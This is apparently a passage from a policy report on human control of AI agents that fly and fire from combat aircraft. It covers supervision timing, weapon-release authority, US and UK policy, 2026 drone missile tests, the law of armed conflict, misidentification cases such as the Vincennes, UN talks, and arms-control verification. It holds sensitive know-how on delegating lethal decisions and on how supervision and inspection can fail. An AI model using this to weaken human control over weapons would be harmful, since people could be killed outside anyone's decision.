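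After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval. Ballistic missiles usually arrive too quickly for crews to get that approval, so the change largely removed Patriot from the fighting. Hawley says that the Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

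A supervisor at the merge has a few seconds, compared with about a minute for a Patriot crew, so the case is a warning against relying on a last-moment veto in a dogfight. It also shows that a team has to test what every supervisor command does in each operating mode.

### What to settle before the fight

The time available largely determines which decisions a person can supervise:

| Decision | Time available | When a person can make it |
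|---|---|---|
| Whether to start the fight | Usually minutes | During the mission |
| Which aircraft to engage | Often tens of seconds | Before the merge |
| Whether to continue after a pass | About 10 to 20 seconds until the next one | During the fight, if the picture is clear |
| Which way to turn at the merge | A few seconds at most | Beforehand, as a rule |
| When to fire the gun | Often a second or less | Beforehand, within set limits |
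| What to do if the link fails | None | Before take-off |

Testers can move some late decisions earlier. For example, they could require the agent to be on a course that keeps safe separation by the time the aircraft are 12,500 feet apart, and the monitor or safety pilot would break off any pass that failed this check. That would leave a person five seconds to respond but make the fight less realistic.

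Before the fight, a person can limit where, when and what the aircraft may attack, and with which weapon. A run-time monitor can enforce the parts of those limits that the aircraft can measure. The limits depend on one another. During a two-minute permission to attack, an airliner flying at 800 ft/s could cover about 16 nautical miles. The supervisor would need to know that the airspace was clear at least that far beyond the permitted area, or be able to withdraw permission when something approached.

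Permission should also apply to one identified aircraft and end if the agent loses track of it. Two aircraft that cross at the merge can swap identities on a sensor display, and the agent might then pursue the wrong one while its permission is still valid. The weapon matters too, because a gun endangers only a small region ahead of the jet, while a missile can travel for miles and, as in the F/A-18 case, home in on a different target.

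ACE began testing limits of this kind in simulation. *Automating Flight Control* reports that two friendly F-16s fought one enemy to test how agents handled restrictions meant to prevent friendly fire. For the Patriot problem, the Defense Science Board recommended a location-based limit, with safe corridors for returning aircraft.

A supervisor should be able to tighten any of these limits at any moment, because a mistaken order to stop usually means only a missed opportunity. Loosening a limit takes as much information and thought as setting it did, so the supervisor should wait until the aircraft have separated to do it.

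## Deciding who authorises weapon release

A fighter has to complete several steps before it can shoot down another aircraft. Software can carry out most of them while a person still decides whether to use force:

| Step | What happens | Can software do it while a person decides on force? |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A sensor picks up an aircraft | Yes |
| Track | The system follows the aircraft and keeps it distinct from others | Yes, if it reports when it may have confused two aircraft |
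| Identify | Someone or something works out whose aircraft it is and what it is doing | Partly: software can gather the evidence, but a person has to judge it |
| Commit | Someone decides to attack that aircraft | No |
| Manoeuvre | The jet flies to a position from which it can fire | Yes |
| Fire | The jet releases the weapon | Yes, within limits set by the person who committed |
| Break off | The jet ends the attack | Yes, and the person must be able to order it too |

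Pilots also use "commit" for the earlier decision to intercept an aircraft, so a safety case has to state which meaning it uses.

A person can most easily lose control of the decision when the target is identified. If a screen shows only the word "hostile" and the pilot has two seconds to respond, the pilot's approval adds little to the software's judgement. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and still accepted the computer's classification. Whoever authorises release needs to see the evidence behind the classification, such as a transponder reply or a flight path, and needs time to reject the classification.

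### Gun shots and missile shots

The chance to fire the gun may last a second or less, and the delay on a satellite link uses up about half of that. A remote operator therefore has to authorise the shot in advance, for example by letting the agent fire at one named aircraft during the next 30 seconds. The agent can keep checking the terms of its permission until it fires, which is about 0.7 seconds before impact for bullets averaging 3,000 ft/s over 2,000 feet.

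A person usually has time to approve a long-range missile shot just before launch. But a missile averaging 3,000 ft/s takes about 40 seconds to fly 20 nautical miles. In that time an airliner at 800 ft/s travels more than five miles and could enter the view of the missile's own radar.

The gap between approval and impact is therefore similar for the two weapons, at up to about 30 seconds for the gun and 40 for the missile. With the gun, the agent can hold its fire if something changes during those 30 seconds, but nobody can call off a missile in flight unless it has a working data link and accepts an abort command. A safety case should state, for each weapon, how long before impact a person can last stop the attack.

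### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Pentagon first issued DoD Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012. It adopted a new edition on 25 January 2023, according to *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed memorandum NSPM-11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). That deadline fell on 3 September, so a team has to confirm which edition governs its aircraft before relying on the 2023 text.

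Under the 2023 edition, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons that an operator watches and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track possible targets, rank them and choose when to fire.

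Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define the phrase or require a person to approve every shot. A US paper for United Nations talks in 2018 called it a flexible term whose meaning could vary with the weapon and the situation. This flexibility makes sense for a policy that covers everything from ship defences to drones, but it means that a safety case has no numerical requirement to meet.

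Autonomous weapons generally need a senior review in addition to the normal one. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the system (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The system needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

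The main exemptions are for:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by striking objects such as missiles;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles in the same way;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for "urgent military need". Congress has since required the Pentagon by law to report any waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration, according to AGORA. It is hard to judge how well the review works. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it.

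The testing duties are closer to what a safety case needs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else end the attack or ask the operator. The primer adds that the system must be tested again if the way it operates changes, for example through machine learning.

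Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary in June to ask how a new edition would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced human judgement (Gallego, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed writing the human-judgement requirement and the review process into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the committee's draft would also require a way to stop the weapon and a database of failures and near misses. The draft would have the Pentagon's operational test office check these weapons, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

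Others want to change the definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours an update. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes that the directive cover command software that selects targets, as well as the drone or missile that strikes them. The 2023 edition arguably covers part of this already, because it defines an operator as a person. If command software picked a target and a drone struck it, no operator would have selected the target. Stating this explicitly would still help, since a reviewer who examined only the drone could miss that the software made the choice.

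### Three agents under the directive

An agent could be limited to manoeuvring, while a pilot chooses the target and pulls the trigger. If the jet is unarmed, the directive does not apply. If it is armed, the jet and agent together are at most a semi-autonomous weapon and need no senior review. But pilots aim a fixed gun by pointing the whole jet, so the agent would largely determine when the pilot could shoot and for how long. The developers would need to prove that no output from the agent can reach the weapon.

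An agent that fires at an aircraft the pilot has named is also semi-autonomous, because the directive lets software choose when to fire. This classification holds only while the agent attacks the right aircraft. If it confuses two jets at the merge, the software has in effect selected a target. The most important evidence is therefore how often the agent confuses aircraft, and whether it holds its fire when it might have confused them. A pilot could probably also name a formation of four as a "specific target group". The directive sets no maximum size for a group, but naming every fighter north of a river would stretch the term much further.

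An agent that picks its own targets inside an assigned area is an autonomous weapon, even if a pilot watches and can stop it, so it would normally need the senior review. An agent that shot down missiles aimed at its own aircraft might be exempt, but one that hunted crewed fighters on patrol would not. A jet with a mode for such patrols would need the review even if its unit never switched the mode on.

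A change of software settings could switch the same aircraft between these three roles. The configuration record therefore has to list the permitted modes, and testers have to show that the aircraft cannot enter any other.

### British government policy

Britain does not sort weapons into the same classes. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can meet this requirement by supervising the weapon as it operates or by setting its limits beforehand. In 2023, a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined.

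The agent that only manoeuvres and the one that fires at a named aircraft could probably both meet the British test. The agent that picks its own targets might meet it too, if a commander set narrow enough limits on the area, time and type of target. British policy relies on a judgement about each system, which avoids arguments over labels. But it has no equivalent of the American definition, from which a developer can tell fairly clearly when a weapon needs extra approval.

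### The missile launches of 2026

In July 2026, Anduril's YFQ-44A, one of two CCA prototypes that fired missiles that year, launched an AIM-120 at a "digital target", one that existed only as data, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice president, said in Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) that the company's software received the target's track, an operator told the aircraft to attack it, and the aircraft fired. Neither account names the operator.

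Reports disagree about whether the missile was live. Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) reports that an Air Force spokesperson called it inert. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (2026) interprets its yellow and brown bands as signs of a live warhead and rocket fuel. This matters for range safety but not for who authorised the shot.

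In November, General Atomics' YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay, again at a digital target, over the Navy's China Lake range in California (D'Urso (2026), in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*). Rogoway does not say who authorised the launch.

The U.S. Air Force's general rule for CCAs is that the decision to release a weapon remains "exclusively with a human operator". This is stricter than the directive, which allows autonomous weapons that pass review. But the announcement that states the rule also quotes General Dale White, who oversees major weapons programmes, as saying that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The announcement does not define these parameters. The two statements are compatible if the parameters include one named target. If a pilot could instead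 give the aircraft an area and a type of target, the aircraft would be making the choice that the rule reserves for a person.

The launches are good evidence that the software can relay an operator's order to a real missile. They provide almost no evidence about identification, because there was no real aircraft to identify. Australia tested more of the sequence in December 2025, when one of its MQ-28A drones destroyed a real target drone with an AIM-120, but the crew knew what they were shooting at. Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot at Woomera* names the target as a Phoenix.

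### The law in air combat

The law of armed conflict applies to an attack whether a pilot or a learned policy flies the aircraft. Many of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977). Britain is a party to the protocol, and the United States, which is not, accepts many of its rules as customary law.

Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilian ones. An enemy fighter is a lawful target, but an airliner becomes one only if its use makes it a military objective. The *Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare* (2009), a non-binding guide by experts convened by Harvard University, lists evidence that can help verify a target. This evidence includes the aircraft's appearance, responses to radio warnings, radar and infrared signatures, transponder codes, height and speed, and air traffic control information. A dogfighting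 agent that receives only its opponent's position and motion lacks most of this evidence.

Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and it gives similar protection to objects that civilians normally use. Since July 2023, the Pentagon's law of war manual has also told attackers to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

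Even an accurate classifier can mislabel many airliners as enemy fighters. Suppose software recognises 99% of enemy fighters and mistakes 1% of airliners for fighters. If an area contains 50 airliners for every enemy fighter, about a third of the aircraft it labels as fighters will be airliners. The same software would make far fewer mistakes in airspace that airliners had left. A legal threshold based only on the software's accuracy would not account for this difference.

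Nobody may attack aircrew who are parachuting from an aircraft in distress. A dogfighting agent has no obvious reason to aim at a parachute, but it might keep firing at a jet while the crew were escaping. PHANG-MAN's observations could not represent an ejection. Developers would have to add a sensor and a rule for this, or show that a supervisor could stop the attack in time.

Attacking someone who has clearly surrendered is also unlawful. Surrender is difficult in the air because pilots have no universally recognised signal for it. The Harvard manual says aircrew should announce it on a common radio channel, such as a distress frequency, and may have to bail out to make it clear. An agent that cannot understand radio calls would miss the announcement, so a person has to listen for it and be able to break off the attack.

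### How the crew of the *Vincennes* misidentified an airliner

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, climbing and transmitting a civilian transponder code. The cruiser's crew was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter.

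The Pentagon's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the climb, but crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them. An operator had also linked the airliner to a military transponder code, which may have come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. Once someone had called the contact an F-14, the crew tended to interpret new information to fit that identification.

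The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the possible threat. The ship sent several radio warnings, but the airliner could not receive the ones on a military frequency, and its pilots may not have realised that the others were meant for them.

Human authorisation did not prevent the attack, since the captain personally approved the launch. Better software might have prevented it by flagging that the reported descent contradicted the recorded height, but software that accepted the wrong transponder code would have started with the crew's mistake. Testers can recreate this kind of failure in a simulator by attaching one aircraft's transponder reply to another, and can then measure how often the agent or its supervisor detects the error.

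### What a legal review can establish

Article 36 of Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States also carries out legal reviews under its own policy. For a learned agent, lawyers can reach fairly lasting conclusions about the parts that retraining does not change, including the gun or missile, the limits the monitor enforces and the permission a person must give.

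They can also assess how well a frozen version identifies aircraft. If it labels none of 300 representative airliners as hostile, the rule of three puts its error rate below 1% with 95% confidence. In an area with 200 airliner flights a day, that could still mean up to two false identifications daily. Lawyers would need to decide whether other safeguards made this acceptable.

If engineers retrain the network that identifies targets, they have to repeat those tests and the lawyers have to review the results again. If they retrain a separate network that only manoeuvres, the legal conclusions may still hold, provided that network cannot affect which aircraft the jet attacks. This is a good reason to keep the two functions apart, because retraining a single network that flies, identifies and fires could change how it does all three.

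Lawyers could approve a range of future versions in advance. They would freeze the identification software and the weapon limits, set tests that every new manoeuvring policy must pass, and list the changes that require a new review. This seems workable for updates made on the ground, but it would not work for an agent that kept learning in flight, because nobody would have tested the version that fired.

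### The case for and against delegating the shot

Speed is the most obvious reason to delegate weapon release to an agent. A pilot who had to approve every burst of gunfire would miss many of the shots that the agent could take. But this only justifies letting the agent decide when to fire at an aircraft that a person has already chosen as the target. A person often has tens of seconds to choose the target before the merge, so speed is a much weaker reason to delegate that choice.

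Jamming is a better argument for delegating target selection. CSIS calls the link to a human operator the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems. An air force could instead rely on permissions that expire when the link fails, but it would miss some opportunities, perhaps many against an enemy that jams well. However, jamming can also cut off the information an agent needs to identify its target, so mistakes may be most likely in the situations that most favour delegation.

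Supporters can also argue that software would be more accurate than frightened people. The *Vincennes* case supports this, because the crew misread data that the computer had recorded correctly. The Patriot that shot down the Tornado is evidence against it. A sensible design would use both, with a person naming the target and the software blocking the shot if the evidence conflicted. This would catch some mistakes by either one, but not those caused by false data that both relied on.

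CSIS adds that the United States must not wait while Russia learns from using autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Its account of Russia's progress is inconsistent. It says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on individual platforms, but later says that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems. It proposes experimenting during training and exercises, which would not require giving any agent authority to kill.

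Some opponents of delegation hold that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. Supporters reply that missiles already home in on people whom the pilot never sees. But in those attacks someone has usually chosen the target, and an agent searching an assigned area would make that choice itself. Whether this matters when the agent and a person have equal error rates is a moral question, which can't be settled by testing.

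A software flaw can also affect many more aircraft than one pilot's bad judgement. The Air Force intends to field about 1,000 CCAs, according to The Aviationist, and every aircraft running the same version could make the same mistake. Gallego also worried about hurried changes to the safeguards, and the letter warned that foreign adversaries might manipulate the weapons to trigger incidents, DefenseScoop reported. Engineers could fix a flaw across the whole fleet, an advantage over retraining 1,000 pilots, but they would have to find it first.

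Letting an agent choose when to fire at a named aircraft seems defensible if tests show that it reliably keeps track of the right one. The public evidence does not support letting it choose crewed targets for itself. The CCA launches used digital targets, and the ACE agents received their opponent's position from the opponent itself, so neither tested whether an agent can tell an enemy from anyone else.

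### Who answers for an unlawful shot

Under NSPM-11, commanders at every level remain personally accountable, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). A commander therefore cannot simply blame the software, but not every wrongful death is a crime. War crimes generally require intent or, under some laws, recklessness. A pilot who named an airliner as a target through an honest and reasonable mistake would probably not be guilty, but a commander who sent out an agent knowing that it often confused airliners with bombers might be.

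A state is responsible for its armed forces' unlawful acts even if no individual is guilty of a crime. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. The Pentagon disciplined nobody on the *Vincennes*. Gaps in individual accountability therefore exist even without learned agents, but using one can widen them by dividing the decision among the pilot, the commander, the developers and the officials who approved the weapon.

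Investigators could divide responsibility more fairly if they knew what permission the agent had. If it attacked an aircraft outside that permission, they would look first at the design, the tests and the approval. If it stayed within its permission, they would look at who gave the permission and what that person knew. The aircraft should record who named the target, what evidence they saw, when the permission expired and which software version was running when the weapon was fired. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's draft would require part of this record, covering the data and logic behind each choice of target.

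## International rules on human control of autonomous weapons in the air

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

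### What states agreed in 2026

On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted "elements" that a future agreement could contain. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the elements describe a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technical components "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without an operator intervening.

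Because the description depends on what a weapon can do, a fighter with a mode for choosing its own targets would meet it even if the fighter's unit never used that mode, much as under the Pentagon's directive. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". The lawyer Aurel Sari argues in the *EJIL: Talk!* article that the looser new wording could cover any sensor or analysis program that might contribute to an attack. A radar aircraft that passed targets to an uncrewed fighter could then be part of the weapon and need its own legal review. The group's chair said the new wording means the same as the old. An agent that could attack only uncrewed aircraft might fall outside the description, since shooting one down normally kills nobody.

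The members then met in Geneva in November for the convention's review conference, where a majority wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol but could not get agreement to do so. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and that states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

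*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened during the last night. At about 2:00 on Saturday 21 November, it still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed. Løvold favours a treaty and relied partly on what delegates said outside a closed meeting, but JURIST reported the same outcome. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted it.

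No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, where large majorities have backed resolutions on autonomous weapons. In December 2024, the Assembly adopted resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. In November 2025, the Assembly's First Committee approved another resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, and the United States and Israel joined the opponents.

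These votes do not bind anyone, but they suggest that a majority could write a treaty outside the CCW, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties. If they also stayed out of a new treaty, it would not cover most of the uncrewed fighters now in development.

### The safeguards that negotiators removed

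The expert group's draft of June 2026 was much stricter than the text it adopted. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news magazine, lists the clauses that disappeared. Several of them would have mattered for a learned agent:

| Clause in the June draft | What it could have meant for a dogfighting agent |
|---|---|
| States must be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how the weapon works | Developers would need adversarial tests and detailed flight records |
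| No use if the weapon's effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Poor results against unseen opponents could rule out its use |
| No material change of target or mission limits without a person's approval | An agent that switched to another aircraft at the merge would break the rule |
| A legal review after changes that affect how the weapon selects and attacks targets | Retraining the identification software would trigger a review |
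| A limit on the number of attacks | One permission could not lead to a running battle |

These clauses would not have bound anyone yet, because the elements are only a basis for further talks, but their removal shows what states disagree about. Russia, India and Israel said terms such as "traceable" and "explainable" were unclear, although a University of Nottingham representative offered definitions from robotics and AI. Israel also argued that the law requires a reasonable estimate of harm based on the available information, not advance knowledge of a weapon's effects. The United States objected to the clause on anticipating effects because it duplicated another.

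Turkey said nobody could expect absolute predictability from a learning system. Pakistan replied that it wanted predictability, not absolute predictability. Pakistan's position seems workable for a dogfighting agent because testers can put an upper limit on how often it breaks a rule under stated conditions, even though nobody can predict each of its 50 commands a second.

The adopted text keeps a weaker requirement. At the session on 3 September, the chair said that understanding was difficult to ensure, so the text would ensure only that the weapon "can be understood" (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript). A state could claim to meet that standard without showing anyone its evidence.

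### What "human control" would let an agent do

The ICRC and many states want "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The expert group's 2025 draft used "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes a debate over what that phrase meant. Neither phrase has an agreed definition.

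Pakistan proposed a useful distinction between judgement and control, 한겨레21 reports. Judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Control means being able to act on that judgement, for example by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target. A supervisor who sees that an agent is chasing an airliner but has lost the data link can exercise judgement but has no control. A supervisor may also be able to stop an attack but have little basis for judgement because they cannot check the target's identification.

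Applied to the three kinds of agent in the previous section, the two phrases might work out like this:

| What the agent does | Meaningful human control | Context-appropriate judgement and control |
|---|---|---|
| Flies the jet while a pilot chooses the target and fires | Permits it | Permits it |
| Fires at an aircraft that a person has named | Probably permits it, if the person can check the identification and withdraw permission | Permits it, perhaps without a way to withdraw permission if the limits are narrow enough |
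| Chooses its own targets in an assigned area | Forbids it on a strict reading; on a looser one, permits it only within tight limits and under supervision | Permits it if the commander's limits suit the situation |

The terms "context-appropriate" and "meaningful human control" differ most when there is the least time to act. A government that prefers "context-appropriate" can argue that limits set beforehand are enough in a dogfight, because a person has no time to step in. Under "meaningful human control", that lack of time is a reason not to delegate the choice of target at all.

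In September, states disagreed about word order. The June draft called for "human judgement and control", and the adopted text has "control and human judgement". Portugal and Pakistan were among those that opposed the new order, because it could be read as allowing a machine to exercise the control.

### Where the main parties stand

The ICRC's proposals would restrict air combat less than its public appeals might suggest. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. It would limit other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A fighter is military by nature, and the agent's target profile would represent an aircraft, so the ban would probably not cover an agent that attacks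 crewed fighters, even though its attacks would kill pilots. The agent would still have to meet the ICRC's demands for predictability and human control, which might be harder for a learned agent.

The United States favours voluntary rules. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully applies, that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should choose its own form of human control (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Under Russia's approach, a state could approve any of the three agents by its own standards.

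China's position is less clear. At the same meeting it welcomed the expert group's report and supported continuing to develop rules, provided that states agreed on the next step by consensus. In a 2022 working paper it had proposed banning weapons that combine several features, including no human intervention at any stage, no way to stop the weapon once launched, and an ability to learn beyond what people expect. A frozen agent with an off switch would lack the last two features, so China could support this ban and still field one.

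Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Austria told the preparatory meeting that people must always stay in control and that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining issues. Switzerland described the draft's logic as "two-tier", with bans on some autonomous weapons and regulation of others.

The number of states that said the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). JURIST reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument. That is a looser test, so the two counts are not directly comparable.

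### Is air combat an easier case?

A supporter of autonomy in air combat could argue that the targets are military aircraft and that few civilians are nearby. The ICRC's reasoning supports part of this argument. The ICRC says that attacks on objects that are military by nature carry a significantly lower risk of hitting something that has become civilian. An enemy fighter remains a military object, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon.

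This helps only once someone has established that the aircraft is a fighter. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* points out that knowing rocket launchers are lawful targets does not show that the vehicle a sensor has found is a launcher. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by AWS*, concludes that an attacker cannot finish verifying a target when switching the weapon on, because the duty to verify concerns the particular object that the weapon later selects. Lawyers disagree about how specific a target must be, and SIPRI (2023), a Stockholm research institute, notes that some accept a class of targets.

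If Sari is right, a commander cannot verify targets just by marking an area on a map and permitting attacks on fighters inside it. Either the agent must do part of the verification in flight, or a person must do it before each attack. An agent that fires only at a specified aircraft avoids much of this problem as long as it keeps track of that aircraft.

The "easier case" argument is weakest in peacetime, when fighters regularly intercept aircraft that stray or do not answer the radio, most of which are harmless. In September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 that had wandered into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people. The fighter pilot had followed the airliner and seen its lights. Investigators for the International Civil Aviation Organization later found that Soviet commanders had assumed it was an American reconnaissance aircraft.

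Military aircraft are not fair targets in peacetime either. In September 2022, a Russian fighter launched a missile near a British surveillance aircraft carrying up to 30 people over the Black Sea. Russia blamed a malfunction, but the BBC reported a year later that the pilot had mistaken an unclear message from a ground controller for permission to fire. The missile missed, but if it had hit, the crisis would have been worse because the aircraft was military.

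Learned agents may be particularly unsuited to such encounters because of how they train. Every aircraft PHANG-MAN met was an enemy it had to shoot down, so it never had to fly alongside a lost airliner, signal to its crew and leave. Developers could train another agent for intercepts, but skill in a dogfight would be weak evidence of how well it performed them.

Air combat therefore seems an easier case than ground combat in a declared war, in airspace that civil aircraft have left. It is not obviously easier in a crisis, before anyone has decided to go to war, when airliners may still be flying.

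### Escalation between agents

Another danger is that autonomous fighters could exchange fire too quickly for a commander to intervene. Suppose two uncrewed fighters are two nautical miles apart and one fires by mistake. A missile averaging 3,000 ft/s covers that distance in about four seconds. If the agent flying the other fighter fires back within half a second, the exchange is over in less than five seconds. A commander who needs ten seconds to understand the situation would be too late to stop it.

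Rare mistakes could also add up. If each agent mistakes a harmless manoeuvre for an attack once in 10,000 encounters, the chance of at least one mistaken attack in 1,000 encounters between two such agents is about 18%. This error rate is hypothetical, and nobody has published a real one. Agents from rival countries would not have trained or been tested against each other, so neither country's tests would show how they behave together.

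The evidence that this would lead to war is thin. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which the speed of the players' autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. That makes the danger plausible, but the crisis was invented. Real encounters can go wrong even with people in control. In 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with a US surveillance aircraft near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. The two governments had time to settle the matter by diplomacy because nobody had fired.

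Uncrewed aircraft might make some incidents less dangerous. When Iran shot down a US surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. This is only one case, however, and the same reasoning might encourage governments to send drones into encounters where they would not risk a pilot.

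It is well established that misidentification and unsafe intercepts happen, and that software can act faster than a commander. It is still conjecture that fights between agents would start wars that human pilots would have avoided, but the potential harm is large enough to justify taking easy precautions without waiting for proof.

### Why a breach would be hard to detect

Arms-control inspectors can count missiles and measure their launchers, but they cannot tell by looking at an uncrewed fighter whether a person approves each shot or the agent chooses every target. Both versions may have the same airframe, weapons and data link.

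Inspecting the software would not solve this. Governments would be reluctant to show a rival the code and network of a front-line weapon, because the rival could use them to train an attacker against it. The inspection would also go out of date quickly, because engineers can revise the software overnight, as they did with the X-62A.

A digital fingerprint could show that a file matches one a state declared earlier, without revealing the file's contents. But inspectors would still need to know that the aircraft was running only that file, and that the file did what the state said.

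An aircraft's behaviour gives only limited evidence of whether a person controls its weapons. An aircraft that fires a tenth of a second after a target appears cannot have waited for a person to approve that shot. But a person might have chosen the target a minute earlier, and a state could hide full autonomy by programming a delay. An aircraft that keeps selecting and attacking new targets after jamming has cut its link provides stronger evidence of autonomy, though outsiders would probably see this only in war.

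### What the proposed remedies could do

Flight logs would help investigators after an incident, but the accused state would hold them and could alter them or keep them secret. It could make later changes detectable by computing a cryptographic hash of each log and promptly giving the hash to a neutral body. A matching hash would show that the log had not changed since then, but not that the original entries were true. Logs are therefore most useful to a state that wants to investigate its own mistakes or prove its innocence.

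Limits on the use of autonomous weapons are easier to check when they cover behavior that other states can observe. CNAS (2021), a Washington research institute, proposed principles for how armed forces should use autonomous functions instead of defining the weapons. States could go further and agree to keep armed uncrewed aircraft a set distance from the other side's aircraft in peacetime, for example 20 nautical miles. Radar could detect a breach whatever software the aircraft was running. A limit on how many attacks an agent may make without a new order would do more to contain a mistake, but other states could not verify it.

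Rules about visible conduct have a precedent. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their ships and aircraft would not simulate attacks on each other at sea, and that their navies would meet regularly to discuss incidents. A similar agreement could require uncrewed fighters to identify themselves as uncrewed, answer radio calls through an operator and break off when asked. It would not require software inspections, but it would not guarantee safety either. The United States and China agreed in 1998 to consult on safety at sea, and their aircraft still collided near Hainan three years later.

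Shared testing standards face a conflict between safety and secrecy. A state that published how often trained attackers beat its agent could help its enemies look for weaknesses. Tests of whether software can recognise airliners are less sensitive, because every state has an interest in not shooting them down. Governments could agree on a common set of recorded civil flights, including some with faulty transponders or unusual routes, and publish their error rates. They could start without a treaty, but they would still have to trust each other to test the versions they actually fly.
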